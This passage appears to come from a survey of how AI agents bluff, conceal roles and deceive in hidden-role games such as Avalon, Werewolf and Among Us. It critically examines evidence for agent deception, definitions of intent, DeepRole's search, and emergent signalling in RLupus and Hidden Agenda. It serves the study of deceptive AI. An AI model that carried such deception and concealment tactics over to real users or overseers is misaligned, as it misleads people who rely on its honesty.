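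The agreement figures from Milkowski and Weninger are harder to interpret because they don't correct for chance. On a sample of 50 messages, two people gave the same deception label 73% of the time, and Google's Gemini agreed with people 86% of the time. Gemini then labelled the full set and put 91% of deceptive messages under equivocation (vague or noncommittal language). Two labellers who assigned labels at random in Gemini's proportions would agree about 84% of the time. If the 50 messages had the same mix, Gemini's agreement with people would be barely above chance, and the two people's agreement with each other would be below it. The people may have used the rarer labels more than Gemini did, but then the 91% figure is doubtful.

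Labels are much more reliable when they can be checked against the game log. The log shows whether "I was the Seer last night" is true, but not whether a vague remark is meant to deceive. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) had a language model label statements from human Werewolf games by checking them against the players' roles and recorded night actions. People agreed with 96.6% of the labels in a sample.

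Asking speakers whether they were being deceptive doesn't solve the problem. In Agarwal and colleagues' games, agents stated after each message whether it had been deceptive. According to the detailed results, werewolves said yes for 56 of 74 statements (76%) and villagers for 107 of 150 (71%), although villagers had little to hide. The paper's abstract gives a rate of only 31% for werewolves, so these figures are uncertain. Listeners' judgments matched the speakers' labels only about half the time, but labels that barely distinguish werewolves from villagers are a poor standard for judging listeners' accuracy.

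Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, avoid the issue by choosing each label before the message is written. They assigned each player in 250 simulated Avalon games a tactic, such as "reverse accusations", and had language models write a suitable line. Human checkers agreed very closely on which candidate explanation of a round was better (κ above 0.9), but that figure doesn't measure agreement on whether a message was a bluff. Data made this way can help train a detector, but it can't show how often agents would choose these tactics themselves.

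Labellers can also agree closely without measuring deception. Three people who rated 392 statements from Cui and colleagues' games agreed closely on qualities such as excessive self-defence, on which they rated werewolves higher. But they were judging how a statement sounded, and an innocent player under suspicion can sound defensive too. Some studies instead test whether a reader can identify the hidden team. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) uses a language model to guess the mafia from transcripts, which allows a comparison between human and AI players. The five models that Cui and colleagues tested could guess a speaker's side from a single statement 61–70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A low score can mean either that the players hid well or that the reader was poor.

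### Commentary on a single game

Many of the best-known examples of bluffing by AI agents, including DeepNash's use of a Scout in Stratego and DeepRole's play as Merlin in Avalon, come from someone watching one game and explaining a striking move. A commentator can notice things that no one thought to count, but assumes that the move was typical of the agent and that the suggested reason was the real one.

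Shkolnikov imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of runs, it trades and then denies it, which looks like a cover-up. An observer who saw only one of those runs could not tell that the denial had nothing to do with the trade. A commentator who can choose from thousands of games is even more likely to find something that looks like a clever deception.

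### Does deception have to be intended?

Part of the disagreement about these studies is over the meaning of "deception". Under the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a deceiver intentionally causes someone to believe something the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can deceive by accident. In one of the entry's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers would say she deceived him, while many others would say she only misled him.

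Saad and colleagues use a traditional definition for Avalon. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) advises caution with such language unless researchers can show that the agent privately represents the truth accurately while misleading others.

Functional definitions look at effects and leave out intention. Park and colleagues, as Shkolnikov summarises them, count as deception any systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. *AI Deception* (2025) requires that a signal cause false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. Taylor and Bergen borrow their definition from research on animals, where intentions are also hard to establish. In practice, they ask whether a false message would help the sender if a trusting, rational receiver acted on it, so nobody actually has to believe it. The earlier definition of a bluff is also functional,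 but it requires an effect on what others believe.

The main objection to functional definitions is that they can count ordinary errors as deceit. A language model might repeat a popular misconception because it was common in its training data, and the falsehood might happen to help the model's side. Shkolnikov argues that evidence of deceit should show that the benefit of misleading someone influenced what the agent chose to say. One test is to compare falsehoods that help the agent, such as denying a trade that took place, with falsehoods that don't, such as admitting to a trade that never happened. This would rule out many ordinary errors without requiring access to the agent's internal states.

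Intention can also be defined by behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies a definition that Ward developed with other colleagues. One agent deceives another about a claim if the claim is false, the second agent believes it, the first does not believe it, and the first intentionally influences the second's decision. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim was true and would have acted differently had it seen that the claim was false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to another policy once that outcome was guaranteed.

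One example is a small war game in which the first player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only that player knows which. The first player defends or retreats, and the opponent sees this before deciding whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only if the first player is weak. The first player gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

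If the opponent attacks only players who retreat, a weak player gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, so it defends. The opponent then holds back, just as it would if it had seen that the player was strong. If the opponent were never going to attack, the weak player would get 3 points for retreating and only 2 for defending, so it would retreat. The weak player therefore defends to prevent the attack, and by this definition it deceives the opponent on purpose, regardless of what it is thinking, if anything.

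Testing for intention in this way requires access to the agents, because it depends on a comparison with a situation that never occurred. Sahbane and colleagues check every possible starting situation, which is easy in the war game but, as they acknowledge, may not be feasible in larger games. Without saved agents, researchers can still show from a log that a player said something it had the information to know was false, that listeners voted differently afterwards, and that the player's team gained. This is most of what a functional definition requires, but showing that the message caused the change in votes still requires a replay or a controlled comparison.

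Even if a test showed that an agent intended to deceive others, it would not show that the agent came up with that goal itself. The rules of a hidden-role game give the impostor a reason to mislead the other players before its first move, and Shkolnikov warns against treating the aims of an assigned role as the model's own.

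## Search and self-play in Avalon, and games against people

DeepRole, the Avalon agent whose Merlin seemed to feign ignorance, played more than two thousand games with people, which few agents in this field have done. It learned without data from human games, but its designers built in much of the reasoning that concealment requires.

### How DeepRole chooses a move

DeepRole plans with counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that had already worked well in poker. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary strategy for every player in every situation and improves it over many rounds. In each round, it works out how much better a player would have done by always choosing a particular option in a given situation than by following the current strategy. This difference is the player's regret about that option. The algorithm keeps a running total for each option, resets the total to zero if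 it becomes negative, and in the next round chooses option a with probability

σ(a) = R(a) / Σ R,

where R(a) is the total for that option and Σ R is the sum over all the options. If the totals are 3 for approving a team and 1 for rejecting it, the player approves three times in four. The strategy that comes out at the end is an average over the rounds.

This process can produce a bluff without any reward for bluffing, because it calculates the strategies for all the roles together. Suppose Merlin always rejected teams containing a Spy. The Assassin would learn to name whoever had voted that way, Merlin's team would lose more games, and the calculated regret for not occasionally approving such a team would grow.

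Avalon is too large for DeepRole to search to the end of the game at every move, so it looks ahead as far as the next team proposal and then uses a neural network to estimate how the game will turn out. It has 45 of these networks, one for each combination of successful missions (zero to two), failed missions (zero to two) and proposal number in the round (one to five) that an unfinished game can have. Each network takes in the current proposer and the probabilities of the 60 possible role assignments, and estimates the Resistance's chance of winning under each assignment.

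Serrino and colleagues trained the networks backwards from the end of the game. For each network, they generated 120,000 random situations, ran 1,500 rounds of regret minimisation on each situation, and trained the network to predict the results. They then used the networks for later stages to help solve the earlier ones. Training took about two days on 480 processor cores. "Self-play" has a narrower meaning here than in most studies in this field, because the algorithm played all five seats but in short stretches of the game that began from randomly generated beliefs.

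### Working out who is a Spy

At the start of a game, DeepRole gives each of the 60 role assignments the same probability. It updates these probabilities after every public event using

b(ρ | h) ∝ b(ρ) × c(ρ, h) × Πᵢ πᵢ(h, ρ).

Here ρ is a role assignment, h is everything that has happened in public, and b(ρ) is the starting probability of ρ. The term πᵢ(h, ρ) is the probability that player i would have made the observed moves, given the role and knowledge that ρ assigns them. The term c(ρ, h) is 0 if the events rule out the assignment and 1 otherwise. DeepRole then rescales the results to add up to 1.

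Suppose, for example, that players A and B go on the first mission and one failure card turns up. At least one of them must be a Spy, which rules out three of the ten possible pairs of Spies (C and D, C and E, and D and E). Each pair allows six assignments of the special roles, so 42 of the 60 assignments remain. Suppose also that a Spy on a mission plays failure 80% of the time. The probability of exactly one failure card is then 0.8 if only one of the two is a Spy and 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 if both are. An outside observer's beliefs change as follows.

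| | A is a Spy | C is a Spy | A and B are both Spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mission | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| After removing impossible assignments | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| After allowing for how Spies play | 53% | 31% | 6% |

The players know more than this observer. If A is on the Resistance, A now knows for certain that B is a Spy. But a Spy in A's position would also want to blame B, so the others can't simply trust A's accusation.

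The algorithm has to remove impossible assignments explicitly because it calculates each player's probabilities separately. Resistance members always play success, so the failure card means that A and B cannot both be on the Resistance. But the algorithm checks only whether each player alone would have followed the rules, so without the correction, the assignment that puts both on the Resistance would keep its full weight. In games between different versions of the agent, the weakest version lacked both this step and a network layer designed to estimate win probabilities.

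DeepRole uses the same calculation to estimate how an outside observer would interpret its own moves, according to MIT News' *Bot can beat humans in multiplayer hidden-role games*. Serrino gives the example of a two-player mission that fails with DeepRole on the team. The agent probably won't propose the same pair again, because the other players now distrust it. An innocent player has the same reason to avoid that proposal, so managing suspicion this way is not necessarily deceptive.

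### Results against people

Serrino and colleagues connected DeepRole to ProAvalon.com, a website where people play Avalon, and collected 2,189 games that mixed humans and agents. The humans could use the site's chat, but DeepRole did not write messages or process what others wrote. One human joined four DeepRole agents in 1,451 of the games, while one DeepRole agent joined four humans in only 80.

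The table gives the fifth player's win rate in each kind of group, with standard errors. A standard error indicates how far a figure might be off by chance, and a difference smaller than about two standard errors could easily be luck.

| Fifth player's role | DeepRole joining four DeepRole agents | Human joining four DeepRole agents | DeepRole joining four humans | Human joining four humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
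| All roles | 46.9% ± 0.6 | 38.8% ± 1.3 | 60.0% ± 5.5 | 48.1% ± 1.2 |
| Resistance | 34.4% ± 0.7 | 25.6% ± 1.5 | 51.4% ± 8.2 | 40.3% ± 1.5 |
| Spy | 65.6% ± 0.9 | 57.8% ± 2.0 | 67.4% ± 7.1 | 59.7% ± 1.9 |

Playing with four humans, DeepRole won 60.0% of its games, compared with 48.1% for a human in the same seat. The gap of 11.9 percentage points is just over twice its standard error of 5.6. But DeepRole was a Spy in 43 of the 80 games (54%), when the expected share is 40%, and Spies won more often than the Resistance. With the usual mix of roles, its win rate would have been about 57.8% and its lead 9.7 points, which is less than twice the standard error. Its separate leads as Resistance and as Spy are even less certain. DeepRole was probably better than the average human on the site, but 80 games are too few to be sure, and Serrino and colleagues had no way to measure how good those humans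 were.

The evidence from the other groups is much stronger. When a human took the fifth seat among four DeepRole agents, that player's side had a win rate about eight percentage points lower than when a fifth DeepRole agent played. Some of this difference may arise because each DeepRole agent interprets the others' moves by assuming that they play as it would, which fits another DeepRole agent better than a human. DeepRole was also compared with five other programs in the fifth seat. It always did better than any of them when at least two of the other four players were DeepRole agents, and usually did better when fewer were.

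Even when all the players were DeepRole agents, familiar with one another's play, the Resistance won only about a third of games. That is half the rate that Carminati and colleagues calculated for optimal play with private messages.

The humans knew which players were agents, and it is hard to say whom this helped. People who had played with DeepRole before could have learned its habits. But everyone expected the agent to be silent, so its silence probably drew less suspicion than a person's would have. Because it was silent, DeepRole also never had to defend a lie under questioning, which is a large part of playing a Spy among humans.

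DeepRole could interpret human moves to some extent. When it played as a Resistance member with four humans, it quickly assigned a high probability to the real pair of Spies in games where three missions succeeded. In games where three missions failed, it often had not identified them. Its estimates also improved as it observed games played only by humans.

### The Merlin who seemed ignorant

The Merlin example comes from the first of two games that human players recorded and discussed on video. Serrino and colleagues summarise the commentary but do not report how often DeepRole played like this.

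The human in that game was an ordinary Resistance member who had identified both Spies after two failed missions and one success. During the proposals for the last two missions, his Resistance teammates, not just Merlin, rejected teams without Spies. The group eventually approved the teams, the missions succeeded, and the Resistance won.

A simple calculation shows why such votes could be useful. Suppose that Merlin approved teams without Spies 90% of the time and the other two Resistance members approved them half the time. The Assassin starts with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. A single approval from one Resistance player would raise the probability that this player was Merlin to

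0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 47%.

If Merlin also approved such teams only half the time, the vote would reveal nothing. The Resistance might then lose a good team, although players can propose the same people again unless it is the fifth attempt.

The other teammate's rejections fit this explanation, since Merlin has to vote like the others to blend in. But DeepRole agents might also reject good teams whatever their role. Whitehouse (2014), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for games with Hidden Information and Uncertainty*, studied agents that played The Resistance, the game on which Avalon is based. The Resistance has no Merlin, yet these agents almost always voted down the first four proposals for the first mission so that the fifth player could choose the team. A commentator who saw one of them reject a good team might have mistaken the vote for pretended ignorance.

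To separate these explanations, researchers could compare how often DeepRole rejects teams without Spies when it plays Merlin and when it plays an ordinary Resistance member. They could then recalculate its strategy for a version of the game without the Assassin's guess. If Merlin approved these teams more often in that version, DeepRole was probably rejecting them in the original game to hide Merlin's identity.

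In the second video the human was Merlin and repeatedly proposed teams with no Spies on them. The missions succeeded, but DeepRole's Assassin then correctly named the human as Merlin and the Spies won. A random guess would be right a third of the time, so one correct guess is weak evidence of skill. Human Merlins do leave such clues, though. Chuchro (2022), in *Training an Assassin AI for The Resistance*, found that human Assassins on ProAvalon identified Merlin in 44.8% of five-player games. A simple classifier that saw no chat and used only features such as the number of correct votes and proposals did so in 45.9%. Those games included two extra special roles, so the figures may not transfer exactly to the game DeepRole played. Because the guess is such a clear test of reading other players, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned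 large language models*, later trained a language model to play the Assassin.

### How much of the bluffing comes from the search

Whitehouse's experiments, part of a line of work he published with Peter Cowling and Edward Powley in 2015, show that bluffing can depend strongly on which possibilities an agent considers. The agents do not learn from one game to the next. Before each move, they use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of continuations and gradually focuses on the moves that turn out well. Each simulation starts from a guess about the hidden roles.

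In the basic version, a Spy simulates only games in which it is a Spy. The simulated opponents adapt to this and play as if they knew its role, so acting innocent never appears to help. These Spies won 71.7% of 1,000 games against opponents that did not infer roles from other players' moves, but 5.3% against opponents that did.

Whitehouse then let the Spies also simulate games in which they had a different role, as their opponents would have to. This raised their win rate only to between 9.0% and 11.9%, depending on the version. Adding an explicit rule for bluffing raised it to 37.0%. Under this rule, a Spy looked at the moves that seemed nearly as good as its best one and picked the one that the search favoured most across every role it might have had. When the Spies followed this rule, their opponents also typically assigned a lower probability to the real pair of Spies. This is better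 evidence of bluffing than the win rate because it shows an effect on the other players' beliefs.

With very large searches, Spies that considered other roles eventually did better without the explicit rule than with it. Whitehouse takes this as a sign that bluffing can emerge from search alone. But Spies that considered only their real role also began to improve, though more slowly, once they ran more than 50,000 simulations per move. Whitehouse suggests that their search found no way to win against opponents who seemed to know everything, so they moved at random, which gave the real opponents less information. If so, the extra wins came from concealment that the search had never evaluated as a tactic.

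DeepRole's algorithm always considers every role it might have. It also searches during play instead of relying entirely on what its networks have learned. In tests between versions that ran 10, 30 and 100 rounds of search per move, those with more search tended to do better. The training data included no human play, but human experience did shape the design. According to CBMM's *Friend or foe?*, an article from a research centre involved in the project, Serrino was an Avalon enthusiast whose knowledge of how people play helped to build the inference step.

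The algorithm had to find out when hiding information was worthwhile, such as when a Spy should let a mission succeed, but it was built with the ability to calculate how a move would look to other players. An agent that started with only a general-purpose network would have to learn that ability too.

### Adding a belief model to a learned policy

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) compares agents with and without such a model in a five-player game based on Avalon, with two Spies, three Resistance members, no Merlin and no conversation. The researchers trained the players together and focused on one of the Spies. Unlike DeepRole, this agent picks its moves from a trained policy without searching ahead during play. Each mission was worth +1 to the side that won it and −1 to the other, and the whole game was worth +10 to the winners and −10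 to the losers.

With these rewards alone, the Spy won 34.3% of its games. Sane and colleagues then added a bonus for moves that made the Spy's true role seem less likely to an observer, and the win rate fell to 24.3%. They argue that an agent that hides its role at every step becomes so unnaturally cautious that others notice. The fall could also be due to chance, since the standard error of the second figure is nearly ten points.

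Their own method gives no bonus for hiding. The agent estimates what each other player believes about its role, and a second network learns how much reward tends to follow from those beliefs. Training then favours moves that lead to beliefs that bring reward, whether true or false. When the agent also estimated what each other player could see, it won up to 55.7% of its games, with a standard error of about five percentage points, compared with 34.3% without a belief model.

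The win rate doesn't show whether the Spy got better at hiding or improved in some other way, such as coordinating with the second Spy. All of its opponents had trained alongside it, and Sane and colleagues leave open whether its strategy would work against players it hadn't trained with.

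## Agents that move and vote without language

Carminati and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning research on hidden-role games has usually given the players no way to talk. An agent can then hide its role only through how it moves, and it can accuse someone only with a vote or an arbitrary signal. *Hidden Agenda* and RLupus, a Werewolf environment, are two of the main attempts to test how well agents play under these conditions. Unlike DeepRole, their agents have no built-in rules for deducing who is on which team.

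### The *Hidden Agenda* world

The map is a grid of 40 by 31 squares. Fuel cells lie in rooms near the four corners, and crewmates carry up to two at a time to a grate in the centre. Each player sees an area of 11 by 11 squares that extends nine squares forward but only one back, so an impostor can easily approach from behind. The freezing beam reaches two squares forward and one to either side, and then takes time to recharge. A frozen crewmate stays frozen for the rest of the game and can't vote.

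When a vote starts, all the active players move to a separate room. The vote lasts 25 steps. Everyone begins by abstaining, and a player with votes from at least half of the active players on the last step goes to jail. The crewmates win by delivering enough fuel or jailing the impostor, and the impostor wins when only one crewmate is still active. If neither side has won after 3,000 steps, the game is a draw. Kopparapu and colleagues also considered a reward for voting out the right player, but they don't include it in their list of the game's rewards.

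The researchers trained two kinds of agent. The plain agent has an image-processing network, a memory and two outputs. One output chooses actions, and the other, called the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. The critic is used only during training, to help judge whether an action turned out better than expected. In the modified agent, the critic also receives every player's true role and distance. Another part of the modified agent's network learns to predict the players' roles from the agent's memory, with the true roles as the correct answers.

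During a game, the modified agent sees only what any other player in its position would see. But it has been trained to keep track in memory of who the impostor might be, and it uses the same memory to choose its actions. If these crewmates vote accurately, they have discovered how to use their suspicions, but that training directly helped them form the suspicions.

### Ten runs, three outcomes

Kopparapu and colleagues trained each kind of agent in ten runs of a billion steps each. The table shows in how many runs each type of win was dominant by the end.

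| Agent | Crewmates win by vote | Crewmates win by task | Impostor wins by freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| With role information in training | 3 | 2 | 5 |

If the role information made no difference, all five runs that favored the crewmates would fall in the second row only about 1.6% of the time, so the information probably helped. The comparison can't show whether the critic or the role prediction mattered more, because the modified agent has both. With only ten runs, the split between the three outcomes is also uncertain, and the true share that end in freezing could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

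In the runs that the crewmates came to dominate, they became better early in training at predicting roles. By the end of training, the prediction error was similar across all three outcomes. Kopparapu and colleagues presume this was because the impostors had improved too. Early success at spotting the impostor may have determined a run's outcome, but something else about those runs could have caused both the early success and the outcome.

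The researchers call the three outcomes equilibria, by which they mean basins of attraction rather than Nash equilibria. A ball rolling over hilly ground stops in the first hollow it enters, even if there is a deeper one nearby. Agents that learn together can get stuck in a similar way. If the impostor quickly becomes good at freezing, most games end before voting can help the crewmates much, so they get little reward to learn from and the impostor keeps winning. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, a player might still do better by switching strategy, for example by voting more accurately, but training never leads it to do so.

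The variety of outcomes also depends on the game's settings. Kopparapu and colleagues did one training run for each combination of fuel target, recharge time, voting interval and shaping rewards they tried, and looked for the settings that produced the most diverse strategies. Other settings might lead to the same outcome every time.

### Keeping apart and catching people alone

The most basic behaviours follow closely from the rewards. Crewmates learned to collect and deliver fuel and to keep their distance from other players, which made them harder to freeze, and the impostor learned to freeze them. Kopparapu and colleagues also list chasing and camping, a gaming term for waiting at a place that others have to visit, such as the grate where crewmates deposit fuel. Since every delivery ends there, an impostor could learn to guard the grate without any idea of what the crewmates believe.

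In some runs, the impostor froze only isolated crewmates. This looks more like an attempt to hide, because a freezing that another crewmate witnesses starts a vote, and the rewards did not directly favour avoiding witnesses. However, crewmates who have learned to keep apart are often alone, so an impostor that attacked everyone it met would also mostly freeze isolated players. The evidence for hiding would be stronger if the impostor attacked when no second crewmate was watching but held back in otherwise identical situations when one was.

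Even that would show concealment but not necessarily a bluff, since the crewmates might just remain uncertain. To show a bluff, researchers would need evidence that the impostor's behaviour made it seem innocent, for example that it walked to the fuel rooms when crewmates could see it and that they suspected it less afterwards.

### Are the pairs alliances?

In the runs that crewmates won mainly by delivering fuel, the players tended to stay close together. Kopparapu and colleagues compare this to the "buddy" system in Among Us, in which two crewmates work side by side so that if the impostor attacks one, the other can expose it. To check whether their trained agents were doing this, they ran ten games and measured the distance between each pair of players and how often the pair's final votes matched. They found two pairs of crewmates that stayed close and tended to vote alike.

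But the way the researchers arranged the results guarantees that one pair will look close. They put the impostor first, then the two crewmates who were closest together, then the other two. Four crewmates form six pairs. If the distances were independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 28 squares, they would average 14, but the smallest of the six would average 4. Real distances aren't independent, and averaging over a whole game makes them more alike, so the effect would be smaller in practice. It would be larger if the researchers reordered the players separately for each game than if they did so once for all ten, but it is unclear from their description which they did.

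The second pair is better evidence, because choosing the closest two crewmates doesn't make the other two close. In the same example, the second pair would be 16 squares apart on average, slightly more than a typical pair. If the second pair also stayed near each other, the ordering can't explain it.

The map might still keep two crewmates together, though. Each crewmate is a separate network with its own habits, and two that had learned to fetch fuel from the same corner would spend the whole game near each other without paying attention to each other. Colours changed from game to game, so crewmates couldn't recognise a regular partner by colour, but they might have recognised one by the way it moved.

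The matching votes are weak evidence of an alliance too, because players who observe the same events or vote accurately can agree without one. Players can also see one another's votes and may copy them whether or not they are partners.

The crewmates in these runs therefore seem to have moved in groups more than the ordering alone can explain, and those who were close together seem to have tended to vote alike. This habit would help protect them even if no crewmate preferred one partner to another. Researchers could test for a coalition by sending one partner to a different corner and seeing whether the other follows, or by changing the vote that a crewmate sees from its partner and comparing the effect with that of changing another player's vote. Kopparapu and colleagues saved copies of their agents throughout training, so they could also check whether the agents learned to move together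 or vote together first.

Researchers can also test a method for finding alliances by creating alliances on purpose. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) describes an experiment with twelve agents in three groups of four, in which agents earn more when more of their group choose the same action. The researchers measure how much each agent's internal activity reveals about every other agent's, then divide the agents where these links are weakest. In another experiment, the rewards suddenly change and the agents have to coordinate with new partners. Because the rewards determine the groups, researchers can check whether the method finds the right groups, which is impossible with the pairs in *Hidden Agenda*. But agents in different groups also share no information about which action to aim for, so the method may partly be detecting which agents know the same things.

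### An innocent crewmate goes to jail

Kopparapu and colleagues describe one game in which the impostor, Orange, stays close to Pink, an innocent crewmate, then tries and fails to freeze Pink. In the first vote, most of the votes go to Orange and Pink, and Pink goes to jail. Orange then follows Green and fails to freeze Green as well. In the second vote, Green immediately votes for Orange and hardly wavers. Orange votes first for Green and later for Blue, who is voting for Pink even though Pink is already in jail. Eventually Purple switches its vote to Orange, and the crewmates win.

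The players' movements and votes are facts, but the researchers call their own explanation of them a "post-hoc interpretation". They attribute the first result to confusion about whether Orange or Pink had witnessed the beam, since the two were close together. This is plausible, but the crewmates might also have had a habit of voting for any players who had recently been close together. The researchers describe Blue's vote as clearly incorrect, which suggests that Orange switched to Blue because Blue had become an easy target, but they did not test this.

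A human observer might also see Orange's first vote in the second round as deflection, because it was against the player who had just accused Orange. An agent that always voted for the last crewmate it had chased would have cast the same vote. With more games, it would be easy to tell these explanations apart by looking at cases where the impostor chased one crewmate and a different one accused it.

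Green's vote is an accusation under the definition used here, and a correct one, but it is unclear whether it persuaded anybody. Purple may have followed Green or acted on something it had seen itself. With four active players left, two votes were enough to jail Orange, so Purple's decision could settle the game. Researchers could replay the vote with Green's choices hidden from Purple and see whether Purple still switched. In the two outcomes that favour the crewmates, they vote for the impostor more often than chance, but they could do so even if each relied only on its own observations.

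### Signals with no fixed meaning

In *RLupus*, Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi (2021) gave Werewolf players a separate communication channel. Before each vote, every player sends a signal of one or more symbols. The symbols have no meaning at the start of training, so the agents have to find a use for them as they train. Brandizzi (2024) describes the design more fully in *Conversational Agents in Human-Machine Interaction*.

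Only the villagers learn, while the werewolves follow fixed rules and, in the basic version, choose their targets at random. Villagers receive 25 points for a win and lose 25 for a defeat, 5 for dying and 1 for each day that passes. They also lose reward if they vote for anyone other than the player the group eliminates. Brandizzi explains that this penalty is meant to stop votes from becoming a second communication channel, which is how players have to use them in *Hidden Agenda*. Because the penalty also gives villagers a direct incentive to vote together, agreement among them would not by itself be an emergent coalition.

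With nine players, three are werewolves, and the game starts with a killing. The villagers then have to eliminate a werewolf on each of three days in a row, because a single mistake lets the werewolves draw level. If everyone votes at random, the villagers win with probability

(3/8)(2/6)(1/4) = 1/32,

or about 3%. The table shows how trained villagers did against werewolves that chose at random.

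| Signal | Villagers' win rate | Average length of game (days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 1.55 |
| One symbol with two possible values | 19% | 1.58 |
| One symbol with nine possible values | 21% | 1.58 |
| Nine symbols with two possible values | 45% | 1.90 |
| Nine symbols with nine possible values | 19% | 1.58 |

Even one bit of information per player made a large difference, but the largest channel worked no better than the smallest. Brandizzi suggests that having too many possible messages makes learning harder.

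The length of the games gives some idea of when the signals helped. Every win takes three days. If the villagers with the best channel won 45% of their games and lost all the others on the first day, the average length would be

0.45 × 3 + 0.55 × 1 = 1.9 days,

which matches the reported figure. Assuming that both averages come from the same games, these villagers identified a werewolf on the first day a little under half the time, not much better than the 37.5% expected by chance, but almost never made a mistake after that. One possible reason is that the villagers could infer from the game's continuing at all that their first vote had been correct, and then use what they had seen of that vote. The signals may have been hard to use without such a clue.

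On average, about 47% of voters chose the same target, with or without signals. This figure includes the werewolves' votes at night, which the villagers cannot influence, so it is a poor measure of how well the villagers coordinated.

The villagers also learned to exploit a recognisable habit in the werewolves' voting. Under one of the fixed rules, a werewolf sometimes voted against a villager who had voted against a werewolf. Villagers won 12% of these games without signals and 40% with a single two-valued symbol. When all the werewolves voted against the same villager, villagers won only 3% and 8%. Brandizzi attributes this to retaliation giving the villagers a pattern to detect without giving the werewolves the voting power of a united group.

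### A password instead of an accusation

Villagers could use a nine-valued symbol to name a suspect, or nine two-valued symbols to mark each player as suspicious or not. But a single nine-valued symbol was hardly more useful than a single two-valued one, which suggests that the villagers were not simply announcing whom they suspected. The original experiments did not show what the signals meant.

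*Emergent Password Signalling in the Game of Werewolf* (Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues, 2022) examines the agents' signals, and *Temporal Dynamics in Emergent Communication* (Lipinski, 2025) describes the experiments in detail. Players could exchange signals several times before the final vote, and a vote counted only if a large enough share of the players agreed. The villagers lost two points for each round of discussion that ended without a valid vote.

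In almost all the successful groups, one message made up at least 90% of everything the agents sent. The villagers repeated it in every round and voted out players who sent something else. The message works as a password that identifies the sender as a villager. It makes no claim about anyone else, so the agents still accuse each other only by voting.

*Turing Test via Emergent Communication in the Game of Werewolf*, an abstract of the same work, compares this strategy to a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. The strategy seems more like a password, because the villagers only need to check for one fixed message.

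In nine-player games with the original single round of signals, Lipinski's agents used this strategy to win 99% of games in the best training run, compared with 45% in the original experiments. Lipinski suggests that the original agents may not have finished learning. The average over runs was 78%, with a standard deviation of 32 points, so some runs did far worse. With 36 rounds of signals and the strictest voting rule, the best run won every game, but the average fell to 60%. Across all the settings, more rounds of signals helped the agents reach a 75% win rate sooner in training but tended to lower the average win rate.

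Win rates were also high with 21 players, four of whom were werewolves. Villagers who voted at random would win about 12% of these games, while the original agents won 98% with nine two-valued symbols and 94% with 21 such symbols.

These results depend on werewolves that cannot learn. The password is public, so a werewolf that noticed it could send it too. The proof about Mafia without a detective showed that no system of messages lets the town beat random voting if the mafia plays well. The RLupus villagers did much better than random voting because their opponents never tried to pass as villagers. Making one werewolf repeat the password and checking whether it survived the vote would be a quick test. If the werewolves could also learn, the villagers might keep changing the password, or the signals might become useless.

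The password is also a convention, since any other message could have served the same purpose. A villager trained in a different group would probably not know the password, and would therefore look like a werewolf to the other villagers.

### Unfamiliar players and later games

One way to detect a convention is to replace some of the players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced tests in which agents play in a familiar environment with unfamiliar agents and can't continue training during the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) added *Hidden Agenda*, with minor changes to the rules, and three such tests. In the first, crewmates trained together face an unfamiliar impostor, and in the second, an impostor faces unfamiliar crewmates. The third is the most relevant to coalitions, because two crewmates have to work with two strangers against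 an impostor that is also new to them. If crewmates cooperated only by relying on their training partners' habits, they should do noticeably worse in this test.

These tests are less useful for studying bluffs. The unfamiliar impostors attack as soon as they can and take little care to avoid being seen, so crewmates can do well without detecting deception. The unfamiliar crewmates run away from an impostor that chases them but are not very good at detecting it or voting for it, so an impostor could score highly without learning to seem innocent.

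*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) describes a game with a voting system, but the experiments did not use it. More recent games with movement often have language models as players. Ahn and colleagues, for example, placed agents in Minecraft that see the world in first-person images and move by writing short programs, but these agents can also talk.

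*SocialGrid* (2026) puts language models on a two-dimensional grid much like the one in *Hidden Agenda*. Impostors receive instructions to blend in by pretending to work on tasks, kill only when there are no witnesses, and avoid voting against their teammates. In *Hidden Agenda*, impostors had to learn by trial and error to attack isolated crewmates. An impostor in *SocialGrid* that attacks an isolated crewmate, or protects a teammate in a vote, may only be following its instructions.

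## Language models trained to discuss and vote in Among Us

The Among Us players that Sarkar and colleagues trained can explain their reasons in English, unlike crewmates in *Hidden Agenda*, who can vote against a suspect but can't say why. They learned to discuss the game without any transcripts of people playing it. Much of their training used a reward based on how far each message moves other players' suspicions.

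### The model and the game

The players run on RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. Most language models look back over all the preceding text to produce each token, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. RWKV instead carries forward a fixed-size summary, which keeps the computation for training manageable even though one player's record of a game often runs to tens of thousands of tokens. Training each model took at most two days on a single graphics processor.

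From a typical observation, a crewmate learns which room it is in, which tasks it can do there and that Player Green is leaving for another room. The crewmate then picks an action such as "go north" or "wait". Waiting looks the same to other players as working on a task, so an impostor can appear to be doing a task by waiting.

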